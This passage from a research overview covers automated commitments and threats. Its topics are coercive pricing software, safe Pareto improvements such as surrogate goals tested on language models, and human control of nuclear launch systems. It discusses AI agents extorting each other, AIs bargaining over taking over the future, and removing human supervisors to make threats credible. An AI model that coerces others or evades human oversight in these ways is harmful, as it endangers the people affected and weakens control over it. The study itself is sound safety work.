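A also needs the commitment because, once B is charging $2.15, A could earn about 1.44 by undercutting B at $1.38, compared with 1.21 at $1.93. If B expected this, it would not raise its price. A needs no commitment to cut its price if B disobeys, since that is A's most profitable reply, and this makes the price cut much easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war. In Schelling's terms, the price cut is a warning, and only A's promise not to undercut B has to bind it.

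The example gives these results for different combinations of speed and commitment:

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A has commitment but no speed | $1.14 | $1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| A has speed but no commitment | $1.05 | $1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| A has both | $1.93 | $2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Both sellers form a cartel | $2.00 | $2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

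If A merely commits to a price first, B benefits more than A, because B can undercut it. A gains leverage by committing to a response that depends on what B does, and by responding before B can profit from disobeying. A then earns more than its share of a cartel's profits, and B's customers pay more than a cartel would charge them.

A does not have to respond instantly. If A can respond within 15 minutes and B changes its price once an hour, A's response is in effect for three-quarters of the time B's price lasts. With full commitment, about half of that time is enough for A to earn more than it would in a cartel.

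B can give in without even knowing about the threat. In another version of the model, B sees only its own prices and profits, and adjusts its price in whichever direction seems to raise its profits. Whenever B tries a lower price, A's software cuts its own, so B gains few customers and learns that low prices don't help. In simulations for a revised version of the paper, Brown and MacKay found that a rival that learns its prices quickly ends up near the coercive outcome.

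Some evidence from real markets suggests that pricing software raises prices. Brown and MacKay cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues in which German petrol stations charged more after adopting it. Byrne and colleagues studied a petrol market where a legal settlement stopped one retailer from quickly observing its rivals' prices, and found that differences in pricing speed raised prices. These studies support part of the mechanism, but they do not show that one seller coerced another, because higher prices can also come from algorithms that learn to collude or to predict demand better.

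B could buy equally fast software, which would end A's advantage but might not help customers. Brown and MacKay report that prices stay above the competitive level even when both sellers commit at the same time to rules that react to each other's prices. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) conclude in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* that antitrust law cannot solve the problem, because the harm arises even when firms do not collude.

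### An experiment with binding threats

How much the target had to give up may explain much of the difference between these cases. Seller B earned as much by complying as it would have under ordinary competition, and it faced the same small punishment every time it disobeyed. The MPs would have had to abandon an ally, and automation swayed them only a little. Payne's models would have fallen behind in a contest for territory that only one side could win if they had conceded, and they never conceded anything. On this evidence, automated threats are most likely to work when the demand is modest and the punishment is quick and repeatable. The evidence is weakest for a single enormous threat, the kind that worries people most.

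None of these studies had an AI agent bind itself to a threat against another AI agent. Schwartz and Horowitz told people about a machine that made a threat binding, Payne and Chupilkin let AI agents make only non-binding statements, and Brown and MacKay modeled sellers mathematically. Binding an agent in an experiment would be simple. In the laboratory study *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), for example, participants submit a pricing algorithm that they can test beforehand but cannot change once it is competing.

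A direct test could have one agent demand a share of some points from another, with a punishment available that would cost both of them points. Researchers would compare four versions of the game:

- The first agent makes its demand without a threat.
- It threatens the punishment in a message but remains free to change its mind.
- Software will carry out the punishment if the target refuses, but the target has only the first agent's word for this.
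- The target can read the software and see that nobody can stop it.

Comparing the last two versions would show what verification adds, and comparing the second and third would show whether claiming to be bound works better than an ordinary threat. In half of the games, the researchers would ask the target, before it chose, how likely it thought the punishment was. They would omit the question in the other half, in case answering it affected the choice. They would also need to vary the size of the demand.

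The results could distinguish between two of the main positions on commitment. If Schelling's argument applies to AI agents, many more targets should concede once they can read the software. If capable agents judge a demand by its terms, as Yudkowsky expects, they should respond similarly to the same demand in the last three versions. Letting some targets bind themselves to refuse before the threat arrives would also show how often the two sides' commitments conflict.

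Such a test would need about 200 independent games in each version, far more than 21, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in concessions from 27% to 40%. Researchers would have to repeat it for every model, because models differ so much in how readily they escalate.

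## Safe Pareto improvements: making failed bargains less costly

When an automated threat fails or two locked-in demands clash, both sides can end up in a conflict neither wanted. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) change how agents bargain so that these failures do less damage. Each side still demands as much and gives in as often as before, but if they fail to agree, a less harmful outcome replaces the original conflict.

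A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is "safe" because this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. The idea began with surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, coined the term "surrogate goal" and described such a goal as a "honeypot" for threats.

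### A threat to burn money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertising against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare for such a threat by giving his agent a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat would cost her the same, and it is just as likely to make the agent give in, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

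To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and gain Alice $150, while the advertising would cost Bob $500. Bob's agent gives in to either threat 70% of the time, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails:

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (70%) | Bob loses $200, Alice gains $150 | Bob loses $200, Alice gains $150 |
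| Agent refuses (30%) | Bob loses $500, Alice loses $100 | Bob loses $0, Alice loses $100 |
| Average | Bob loses $290, Alice gains $75 | Bob loses $140, Alice gains $75 |

The surrogate goal cuts Bob's average loss by more than half, and Alice does as well as before. She has no reason to resist it, whereas she might resist a commitment by Bob never to give in.

The agent has to give in to both threats equally often. If it gave in to the money-burning threat only half the time, Alice would average $25 from that threat, so she would go back to the advertising threat. If it always gave in, Bob would lose $200 each time, and rivals who would otherwise have left him alone might start making threats.

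Even if Bob's agent treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making this harmless threat slightly cheaper for her. If Bob's agent takes a threat to burn $90 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertising, Alice averages $78 from threatening to burn money, and Bob still loses only $140. Bob could instead make his agent less willing to give in to the advertising threat. But if Alice failed to notice and made that threat anyway, he could be worse off than before. If his agent gave in only half the time, he would lose $350 on average.

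Bob may not know what carrying out each threat would cost Alice. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers cases where only the threatener knows this, for example because carrying out a threat would damage its reputation. Suppose the advertising would also bring Alice $40 of new business, so its net cost to her is $60. She then averages $87 by threatening to advertise, and threatening to burn $100 instead no longer appeals to her. Bob's agent could treat a threat to burn $60 as equally serious, but that would give a cheaper threat to any rival whose advertising has a net cost of $100.

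Alice also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, and Bob can't easily prove this if the goal is only a line in a private prompt.

### Improving a game without predicting it

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned the idea into a general theory. In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which it trusts to bargain well, but it can't predict what the commission will do. Each commission decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The payoffs, from an earlier draft by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), are as follows (country A's first):

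| | Both countries armed | Both countries unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only A demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one country has an army, it invades the other, and the payoffs are 5 for the invader and −5 for its victim. Both countries therefore arm, and if both also demand the desert, they go to war.

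The parliaments can improve on this by telling their commissions not to raise an army and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each commission then acts on the same payoffs as before, so it should demand the desert exactly when it would have done so with an army. The only difference is that when both demand it, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

In the random equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time and they clash once in 16 games on average, so the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions are more reckless and clash half the time, each country gains 2 on average. If they never clash, neither country loses anything. The parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions will clash. They also don't need to agree on who deserves the desert, because the new instructions don't change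 who gets it when only one side demands it.

The formal definition compares two games that the principals could tell their delegates to play. Let Π(G) be the outcome the delegates reach in game G, and let uᵢ be the payoff to principal i. Game G′ is an SPI on G if, with certainty and for every principal i,

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)).

The Center on Long-Term Risk defines an SPI more broadly, as any transformation of the agents' programs that leaves every agent at least as well off, whichever programs they started with.

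Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions to show that the desert instructions are an SPI. The first is that delegates never choose an action if a different action would be better whatever the other side does, and that removing the worse action would not change how they play. The second is that delegates play two games the same way if the payoffs in one are a rescaled copy of those in the other.

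The second assumption is easier to doubt, because custom and other details that the payoffs leave out can affect which equilibrium people choose. A commission might demand the desert more readily when the worst result is a diplomatic quarrel, even if its instructions say to treat the quarrel like a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer leave such context out of their analysis, so experiments would be needed to test whether real delegates behave this way.

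Each parliament's instructions also have to depend on the other's, because if one country unconditionally gave up its army, the other could arm and get 5. Choosing such conditional instructions is a program game. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every SPI can be the result of a program equilibrium, provided the delegates' ordinary play gives each principal at least what it would get if the others tried to punish it. They also proved that deciding whether a game has an SPI under their assumptions is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does this quickly for all large games.

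Sometimes a single player can create an SPI. Suppose two robots share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal it, so the second wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can bind it not to steal, which makes guarding unnecessary. But the robots also choose between two projects, and the change might affect which one they pick. To prevent this, the owner has the robot choose a project using its payoffs from the original game.

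Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that an owner who alone can commit may not do better by imposing the project it prefers, because the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off. A player benefits from a reputation for resisting coercion and for accepting safe Pareto improvements.

### Agreeing on a fallback after a clash

Two programs can also agree on what to do if their demands clash. In the earlier dispute over a successor's values, A demands a 50% share no matter what, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how each AI could keep its demand and add a fallback:

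1. Each program reads the other to see whether it is willing to renegotiate. If it isn't, the first program acts as it originally would have.
2. If both are willing, each still makes its original demand.
3. The demands clash, so each program names an outcome that would be better for both than the doomsday device. Here, both propose that each AI tries to take over without using such a device.
4. Because the proposals match, both programs carry them out. If they didn't match, B would set off the device.

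This fallback is still a conflict, but a much less destructive one. The AIs could go further by simulating the war and acting as if the result were real. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) suggest a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting a territory as it would have in a war. In the earlier dispute over land worth 100, fighting reduces each country's payoff by 10 and the weak country has a 30% chance of winning. A lottery would raise the weak country's average payoff from 20 to 30 and its opponent's from 60 to 70.

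DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether self-interested players would choose to renegotiate. In their model, each player has beliefs, possibly mistaken, about which program the other will submit, and chooses the program that does best on average given those beliefs. If the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes a different fallback, a player who is willing to renegotiate gets the same result as before. If it proposes the same fallback, the player does at least as well. So being willing to renegotiate doesn't leave a player worse off, as long as the other side doesn't respond by bargaining harder.

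The players still have to choose a fallback, and they may disagree about that too. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals:

| | First principal | Second principal |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its principal's favorite slot, no meeting happens. Renegotiation also fails if each accepts only its principal's favorite as a fallback.

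To solve this, each program names a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. The first assistant can safely include slot 3 because its counterpart gets only 1 there, no more than it would get by accepting slot 1, and so gains nothing by holding out for slot 3. If the second assistant reasons the same way, both sets contain slot 3 and the meeting takes place. Because its set can depend on the other's, the first assistant can leave slot 3 out when a better fallback is available.

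The general theorem guarantees each player at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is what it would get by conceding fully. But DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may fail to agree on anything better than this minimum.

The guarantee is worth more the worse the conflict would have been. If two AIs can split a pie of 100 in any way, an AI that concedes fully gets nothing. The guarantee then saves each AI 100 if the alternative is a war in which each loses 100, but it adds nothing if a failed bargain would only have left both with nothing.

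The theorem assumes that players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and can read each other's code exactly. A program must also be able to verify how the other would have responded to different programs, which is harder than checking what it will do now. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds if players commit one after another, but the center needs to check this more precisely. It is also studying whether a surrogate goal could reduce the verification needed, since the other side might only have to check that the agent's goals had changed.

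### Would cheaper conflict invite bigger demands?

An agent that expects a mild fallback may demand more, much as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. The earlier game in which two AIs can each lock in a demand for 80% of a pie shows how damaging this could be. Suppose a collision originally costs each AI 100, and a fallback reduces that cost to zero:

| | Chance that each locks in | Chance that both do | Average payoff |
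|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 20% | 4% | 44 |
| Fallback, with unchanged behavior | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| Fallback, with AIs adjusting to it | 60% | 36% | 32 |

If the AIs behave as before, each gains 4 on average. If they take advantage of conflict being less harmful, they collide nine times as often and both do worse than they would without a fallback.

An AI will therefore want some assurance before it accepts an SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two conditions that might provide it. Participation independence means that an agent demands the same amount whether or not its counterpart accepts the SPI, so the counterpart doesn't get a worse offer by accepting. Foreknowledge independence means that the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse the SPI.

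An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose an AI expects most others to accept SPIs, and so demands 60% from everyone. If it had known that a particular counterpart would refuse the SPI, it would have demanded 50% from that counterpart. Its demand doesn't depend on whether the counterpart participates, but it does depend on what the AI expected. If the counterpart refuses the SPI and demands 50%, the two end up in a real conflict that they would have avoided had the AI also demanded 50%.

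The Center has not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, an AI may have to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, so that it chooses its demands while caring about the threats they might provoke. A principal that fixed the demands first, knowing that any retaliation would hit only the surrogate goal, would have little reason to moderate them. Oesterheld extends this concern to decisions made long before any bargaining. For example, people might train an AI system differently because they expect a surrogate goal to protect them later.

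Another danger is that a counterpart will refuse the SPI and bargain harder against agents that offer one. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players don't expect this. They reason that an agent can offer its fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder, so a counterpart that did would lose the protection that made harder bargaining attractive.

This reply works only if agents respond to the details of each other's programs. A counterpart might look only at whether an agent uses SPIs, and make higher demands of every agent that does. The Center also reports that the published version of the program is flawed because it offers its fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the Center has yet to confirm it formally.

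### Choosing between SPIs and other strategies

Two parties may insist on different SPIs. In the doomsday example, A might propose a lottery with even odds, while B proposes one that favors B. Both lotteries would be far better for them than the device going off, so they have less at stake in choosing between the lotteries than in avoiding the disaster. But if neither accepts the other's proposal, the device still goes off. The best available reply to this problem is the guarantee that nobody does worse than by conceding fully, which depends on the assumptions about beliefs and verification.

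Oesterheld has raised a different problem, which he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. An SPI that beats an agent's default strategy may not beat every other strategy. Bob's surrogate goal reduces his average loss from $290 to $140, but if Alice knew that his agent would refuse every threat, she might not make one, and then he would lose nothing. Bob might therefore do better with an agent that always refuses than with one that has the surrogate goal and still gives in 70% of the time.

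One answer is to separate the two decisions. Bob can first adopt the surrogate goal and then decide how often his agent should give in, if ever. If some threateners ignore his policy, the surrogate goal still makes their threats less harmful. Another answer is to look for an SPI that improves on any strategy the agents might have chosen, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do with renegotiation. On this view, an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule of refusing unfair offers some of the time could add a fallback for when it refuses.

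### Commitments that rule SPIs out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but worries that an earlier decision could prevent this. For example, an AI that has irrevocably committed to setting off a device whenever someone refuses its demand can't add a fallback later. The race to commit first makes commitments without a fallback more likely, because an agent in a hurry may never consider including one.

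Developers could also rule out SPIs by accident. The Center imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against the AI developing harmful goals. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The company could have made an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human. The exception would need careful wording, since an AI might misjudge whether a change really was a surrogate goal or whether it could still reach anyone.

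Timing can also remove the incentive to use an SPI. If surrogate goals work only when agents adopt them before making other commitments, others may not accept a surrogate goal from an AI that has already made its demands. Even if nothing rules out an SPI, the AIs may not put one in place before a conflict begins.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs both require one side to know something about how the other's agent makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids this requirement with promises that people can check afterwards against what the parties did. A court could enforce such promises, or the parties might keep them to protect their reputations.

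In one of their examples, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy (A's payoff comes first):

| | B announces | B sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| A announces | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| A sends its navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country may expect the other to back down, which would give it 5. No single agreement can match both expectations, because no outcome gives the two countries more than 7 in total. They can instead play a "token game", in which each writes down "navy" or "announce" and both reveal their answers at the same time. For each pair of answers, they have already agreed on a lottery over real actions, which gives each country 2 plus 0.6 times its payoff in the original game:

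| | B writes "announce" | B writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "announce" | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| A writes "navy" | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

(The paper prints −5.5 for the last cell, but the formula gives −4, which the countries could produce with an even chance of war and joint control.) Neither country does worse than in the corresponding original outcome, and each has the same reasons to write "navy" as it had to send one. The extra value comes from outcomes the countries would not reach by themselves, in which both claim the whole seaway but only one sends its navy, with payoffs of 8 and −1.

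The promise is hardest to believe when both write "navy", because a coin toss may then require the countries to fight a war that both would rather cancel. If they expect to cancel it, writing "navy" becomes less risky, and both may do so more often.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose a version in which the players lose money instead of fighting. In their game of Chicken, both drivers get −9 if they crash and 3 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers write down their moves and promise never to actually crash. If both write "dare", each must still end up with −9, so they pay an outsider the combined 24 they saved by not crashing.

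The outsider buys the right to this payment before the game. In the random equilibrium, each driver writes "dare" one time in six, so the payment is owed in one game out of 36 and is worth two-thirds of a point on average. If the outsider pays that amount upfront and the drivers split it, each driver gains a third of a point however the game turns out.

The drivers must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by promising to play recklessly. The outsider must have no influence over their play, and the drivers should not learn the price until after they have played, in case it changes what they expect of each other. The method also requires losses that money can represent, so it would suit two companies better than two AIs fighting over who controls the future.

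To see how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments between the players produced SPIs substantially more often than earlier methods, and with larger gains. But allowing payments tended to make it harder to agree on one SPI, because the players could also bargain over who paid whom. SPIs that change the delegates' goals tended to cause less disagreement. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so the results are better for comparing methods than for estimating how often SPIs would be available.

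### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models would respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumors would have cost. A third version has a pointless threat, which the model should ignore.

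The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step method first asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally had it respond to the rewritten version.
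- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The three steps took place in separate conversations, so the model choosing the response had no information that the original threat was harmless. With that information, it might have been less likely to give in, and Alice would have had a reason to return to her original threat.

Fine-tuning came closest to making the responses match, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt, which told the model to treat the threats equally, did much worse. These results give some support to the assumption that delegates can treat two games with the same structure alike, but only if someone takes care to make them do so.

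The methods also had side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, the models could prevent money from burning when nobody was making a threat. A model should behave in these scenarios as if it had no surrogate goal. The three-step method changed behavior least, by at most 1% to 5% depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall.

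These models are several generations old. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and it refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models would probably follow the simple prompt more accurately, but they might also be better at noticing that a surrogate threat is harmless, and so ignore it.

The models' default behavior was also a problem. In early trials, some never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Either behavior makes surrogate goals trivial to implement, because the model already treats all threats alike. The researchers had to write more elaborate prompts to get varied responses before they could test anything.

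The experiment tested models only as the target, not as Alice, so the results don't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to burn money. The target's only options were to give in or refuse. A real business might instead answer hostile advertising with its own campaign, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to money-burning would be.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study whether current models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out SPIs, suggest an SPI when one would clearly help, and understand the concept when someone explains it. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to agents that negotiate through subagents, then to more realistic simulations. The researchers would also check whether giving a model written material about SPIs improves its behavior.

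Training based on these tests could backfire, because a model that learns to avoid hasty commitments might also put off commitments that would make an SPI possible. The Center therefore intends to focus on clear mistakes in reasoning instead of changing how models bargain in general.

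## Rules and oversight for automated commitments

A person who can cancel an automated threat can prevent it from being carried out by mistake, but the target can also hope that this person will cancel it. Hammond and colleagues warn that this gives competitors a reason to remove the human. In the earlier example, the target would lose 50 if punished. If a supervisor cancels the punishment four times in five, the target expects to lose only 10 by refusing, so the threatener can't demand more than 10. Without a supervisor, the threatener can demand up to 50.

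Whether the extra 40 is worth having depends on how serious a mistake would be. A seller whose software wrongly cuts a price can raise it again the next day, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch.

The supervisor also has to be willing to step in. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system. If supervisors never use an override, it doesn't prevent mistakes, and it may still make an opponent doubt the threat.

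### Promises about nuclear weapons

Limits on automatic responses are most developed for nuclear weapons, though most are only statements of intent. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The readout, a summary of the meeting, doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls the resulting consensus encouraging but nonbinding.

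In section 1638 of the US defense act for 2025, Congress similarly declared it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The text is in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The section is part of an enacted law, but it is headed "Sense of Congress" and contains no ban or penalty.

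The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a pledge from the Trump administration's May 2026 report to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The administration pledged to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both to inform the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons and to carry out those decisions. This covers more than the Biden–Xi sentence, which mentions only the decision itself. But the pledge is national policy, so a later administration could change it.

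Nobel laureates and other experts who met near Rome in July 2026 wrote in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. They also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems. Their appeal does not bind any government, and negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as reckless.

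A draft US law comes closer to a prohibition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control. It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing the committee's bill with the version passed by the House, so the ban was not yet law.

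In a June memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI systems faster while keeping them controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

### The argument for automatic retaliation

Some strategists want less human involvement. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that the United States needs its own automated retaliation system because faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. This applies Schelling's argument to a whole country, since an enemy certain of retaliation has less reason to attack.

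However, an automatic retaliation system lowers the risk of nuclear war only if it deters more wars than it starts. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.2% a year and the system would halve it. If the system also had a 0.2% chance each year of launching by mistake, the total risk would rise from 0.2% to about 0.3%.

The laureates instead want states to lengthen decision times and give up plans for prompt retaliation. A country that can absorb an attack and respond days later does not need a machine to decide in minutes. But its weapons have to survive the attack, and Shanahan warns that AI able to track submarines and mobile launchers could undermine confidence that they would. A government that has lost this confidence will find automation more attractive, even if the risk of a false alarm is the same.

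### Checking that a human is in control

All five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have endorsed human control in some form. But *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) found that states have not clearly defined which actions it covers. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a weapon has a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorize its targets. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can act without approval but the person can stop it.

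A pledge to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launches might not rule out even the Soviet Perimeter system, because it left the launch to an officer.

Inspectors could confirm that a launch needs an officer's key, but not that the officer would ever refuse a computer's recommendation. They would also have to inspect much more than the launch controls. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to Shanahan, and other military networks feed information into them. A president could make the final decision without knowing that AI had shaped the intelligence behind it.

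Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposes "firebreaks", such as keeping AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. Inspectors could probably verify this separation more easily than software, which a state might change after they left. But a false warning could still mislead the officer with launch authority. Kimball also wants nuclear states to report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) adds a proposal for independent audits.

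Secrecy is the main obstacle to such checks. Another is that a government may benefit if its enemies suspect that nobody can stop its weapons, since automated threats made some survey respondents more cautious. Shanahan warns that the mere perception of reduced human oversight could be destabilizing. A state that encourages this suspicion may therefore lead its rivals to automate too.

### Catching clashes before they bind

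Companies may use AI agents for more deals than people can approve individually. Hammond and colleagues propose rules on where AI agents may make commitments and what kinds are allowed. For safety-critical systems, they also suggest enforced pauses in interactions between agents, like the trading halt during the 2010 flash crash.

Three possible rules are inferences from the bargaining models: applying such pauses to individual commitments, keeping a register of live commitments, and imposing a duty to check it. Suppose a commitment becomes binding ten minutes after it enters the register. The two AIs in the earlier example, which need a minute to verify each other's locks, would then both learn of an accidental clash at least eight minutes before either was bound.

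The register would also need a rule for incompatible demands. If the earlier demand stands, the AIs avoid a deadlock but still race to register first. If the register cancels both demands, the AIs have less reason to race. An AI that sees its rival register a demand for 60 out of 100 can register the same demand within ten minutes, which cancels both and leaves the two free to split the 100 evenly.

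Canceling both would let an extortionist remove a victim's commitment never to pay, so the rule would have to exempt commitments to keep what one already has. Even then, a delay would do little against an extortionist who registers a threat weeks in advance. It would also inconvenience honest traders who need a firm offer at once, and leave a gap before any deterrent took effect.

Checking commitments two at a time can miss conflicts among larger groups. If three agents each reserve 40 units from a pool of 100, any two reservations are compatible, but all three together exceed the pool. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network, so a useful check would have to cover chains of commitments as well as pairs.

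A public register might also make threats more effective by giving them the publicity that Dead Hand lacked, and it would reveal a buyer's price limit to every seller. The register could instead keep its contents secret and show agents only whether a proposed commitment would clash with another. Hammond and colleagues recommend developing ways to monitor AI agents while preserving privacy, including computation on encrypted data.

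Encryption would not keep a buyer's limit secret if agents could ask the register unlimited questions about it. A seller who knows that the limit is between $16,000 and $20,000 could find it to the nearest dollar with 12 yes-or-no questions, halving the range each time. The register would have to restrict such queries or charge for them, which would also make honest checks harder or more expensive.

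Hammond and colleagues also support unique identifiers for AI agents, so that an agent can build a reputation. Without identifiers, an owner whose agent broke its promises could replace it with a new one. A reputation can also make threats believable, but to earn it an agent must carry out threats even when doing so harms its own interests, and then escape punishment for them. Reputation is therefore a less convenient tool for extortion than a device that binds the agent at once.

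### Expiry dates and spending limits

Economic models in which short commitments lead to quick agreement suggest putting expiry dates on AI agents' demands. Suppose two agents are negotiating a contract worth 100 that loses 1 of its original value each day until they sign, and they will split whatever is left evenly if neither is committed. One locks in a demand for 60. The other can take 40 now or wait for the lock to expire:

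| Length of the lock | Accept now | Wait, then split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 40 | 45 |
| 20 days | 40 | 40 |
| 40 days | 40 | 30 |

The demand works only if the lock lasts more than 20 days. A demand for 80 would need a lock of more than 60 days, because accepting it leaves the other agent with only 20. A 10-day limit would therefore remove any advantage from demanding more than 55. If both agents locked in excessive demands, they would lose a combined 10 instead of the whole contract.

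An agent could get around the limit by renewing its demand every ten days, so the rule would have to prevent immediate renewals. It would also need an exception for promises, because a lender needs to know that repayment will still be due next year, and a factory owner may need a fixed price for several years before investing. But promises can also be too open-ended. Hammond and colleagues mention the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer has received some of the blame for the company's bankruptcy.

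They also suggest research on agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. Renegotiation would help with honest mistakes, but an agent known to renegotiate invites larger demands, as does one with an exit clause. Rules could at least allow the harmless fallbacks used in safe Pareto improvements.

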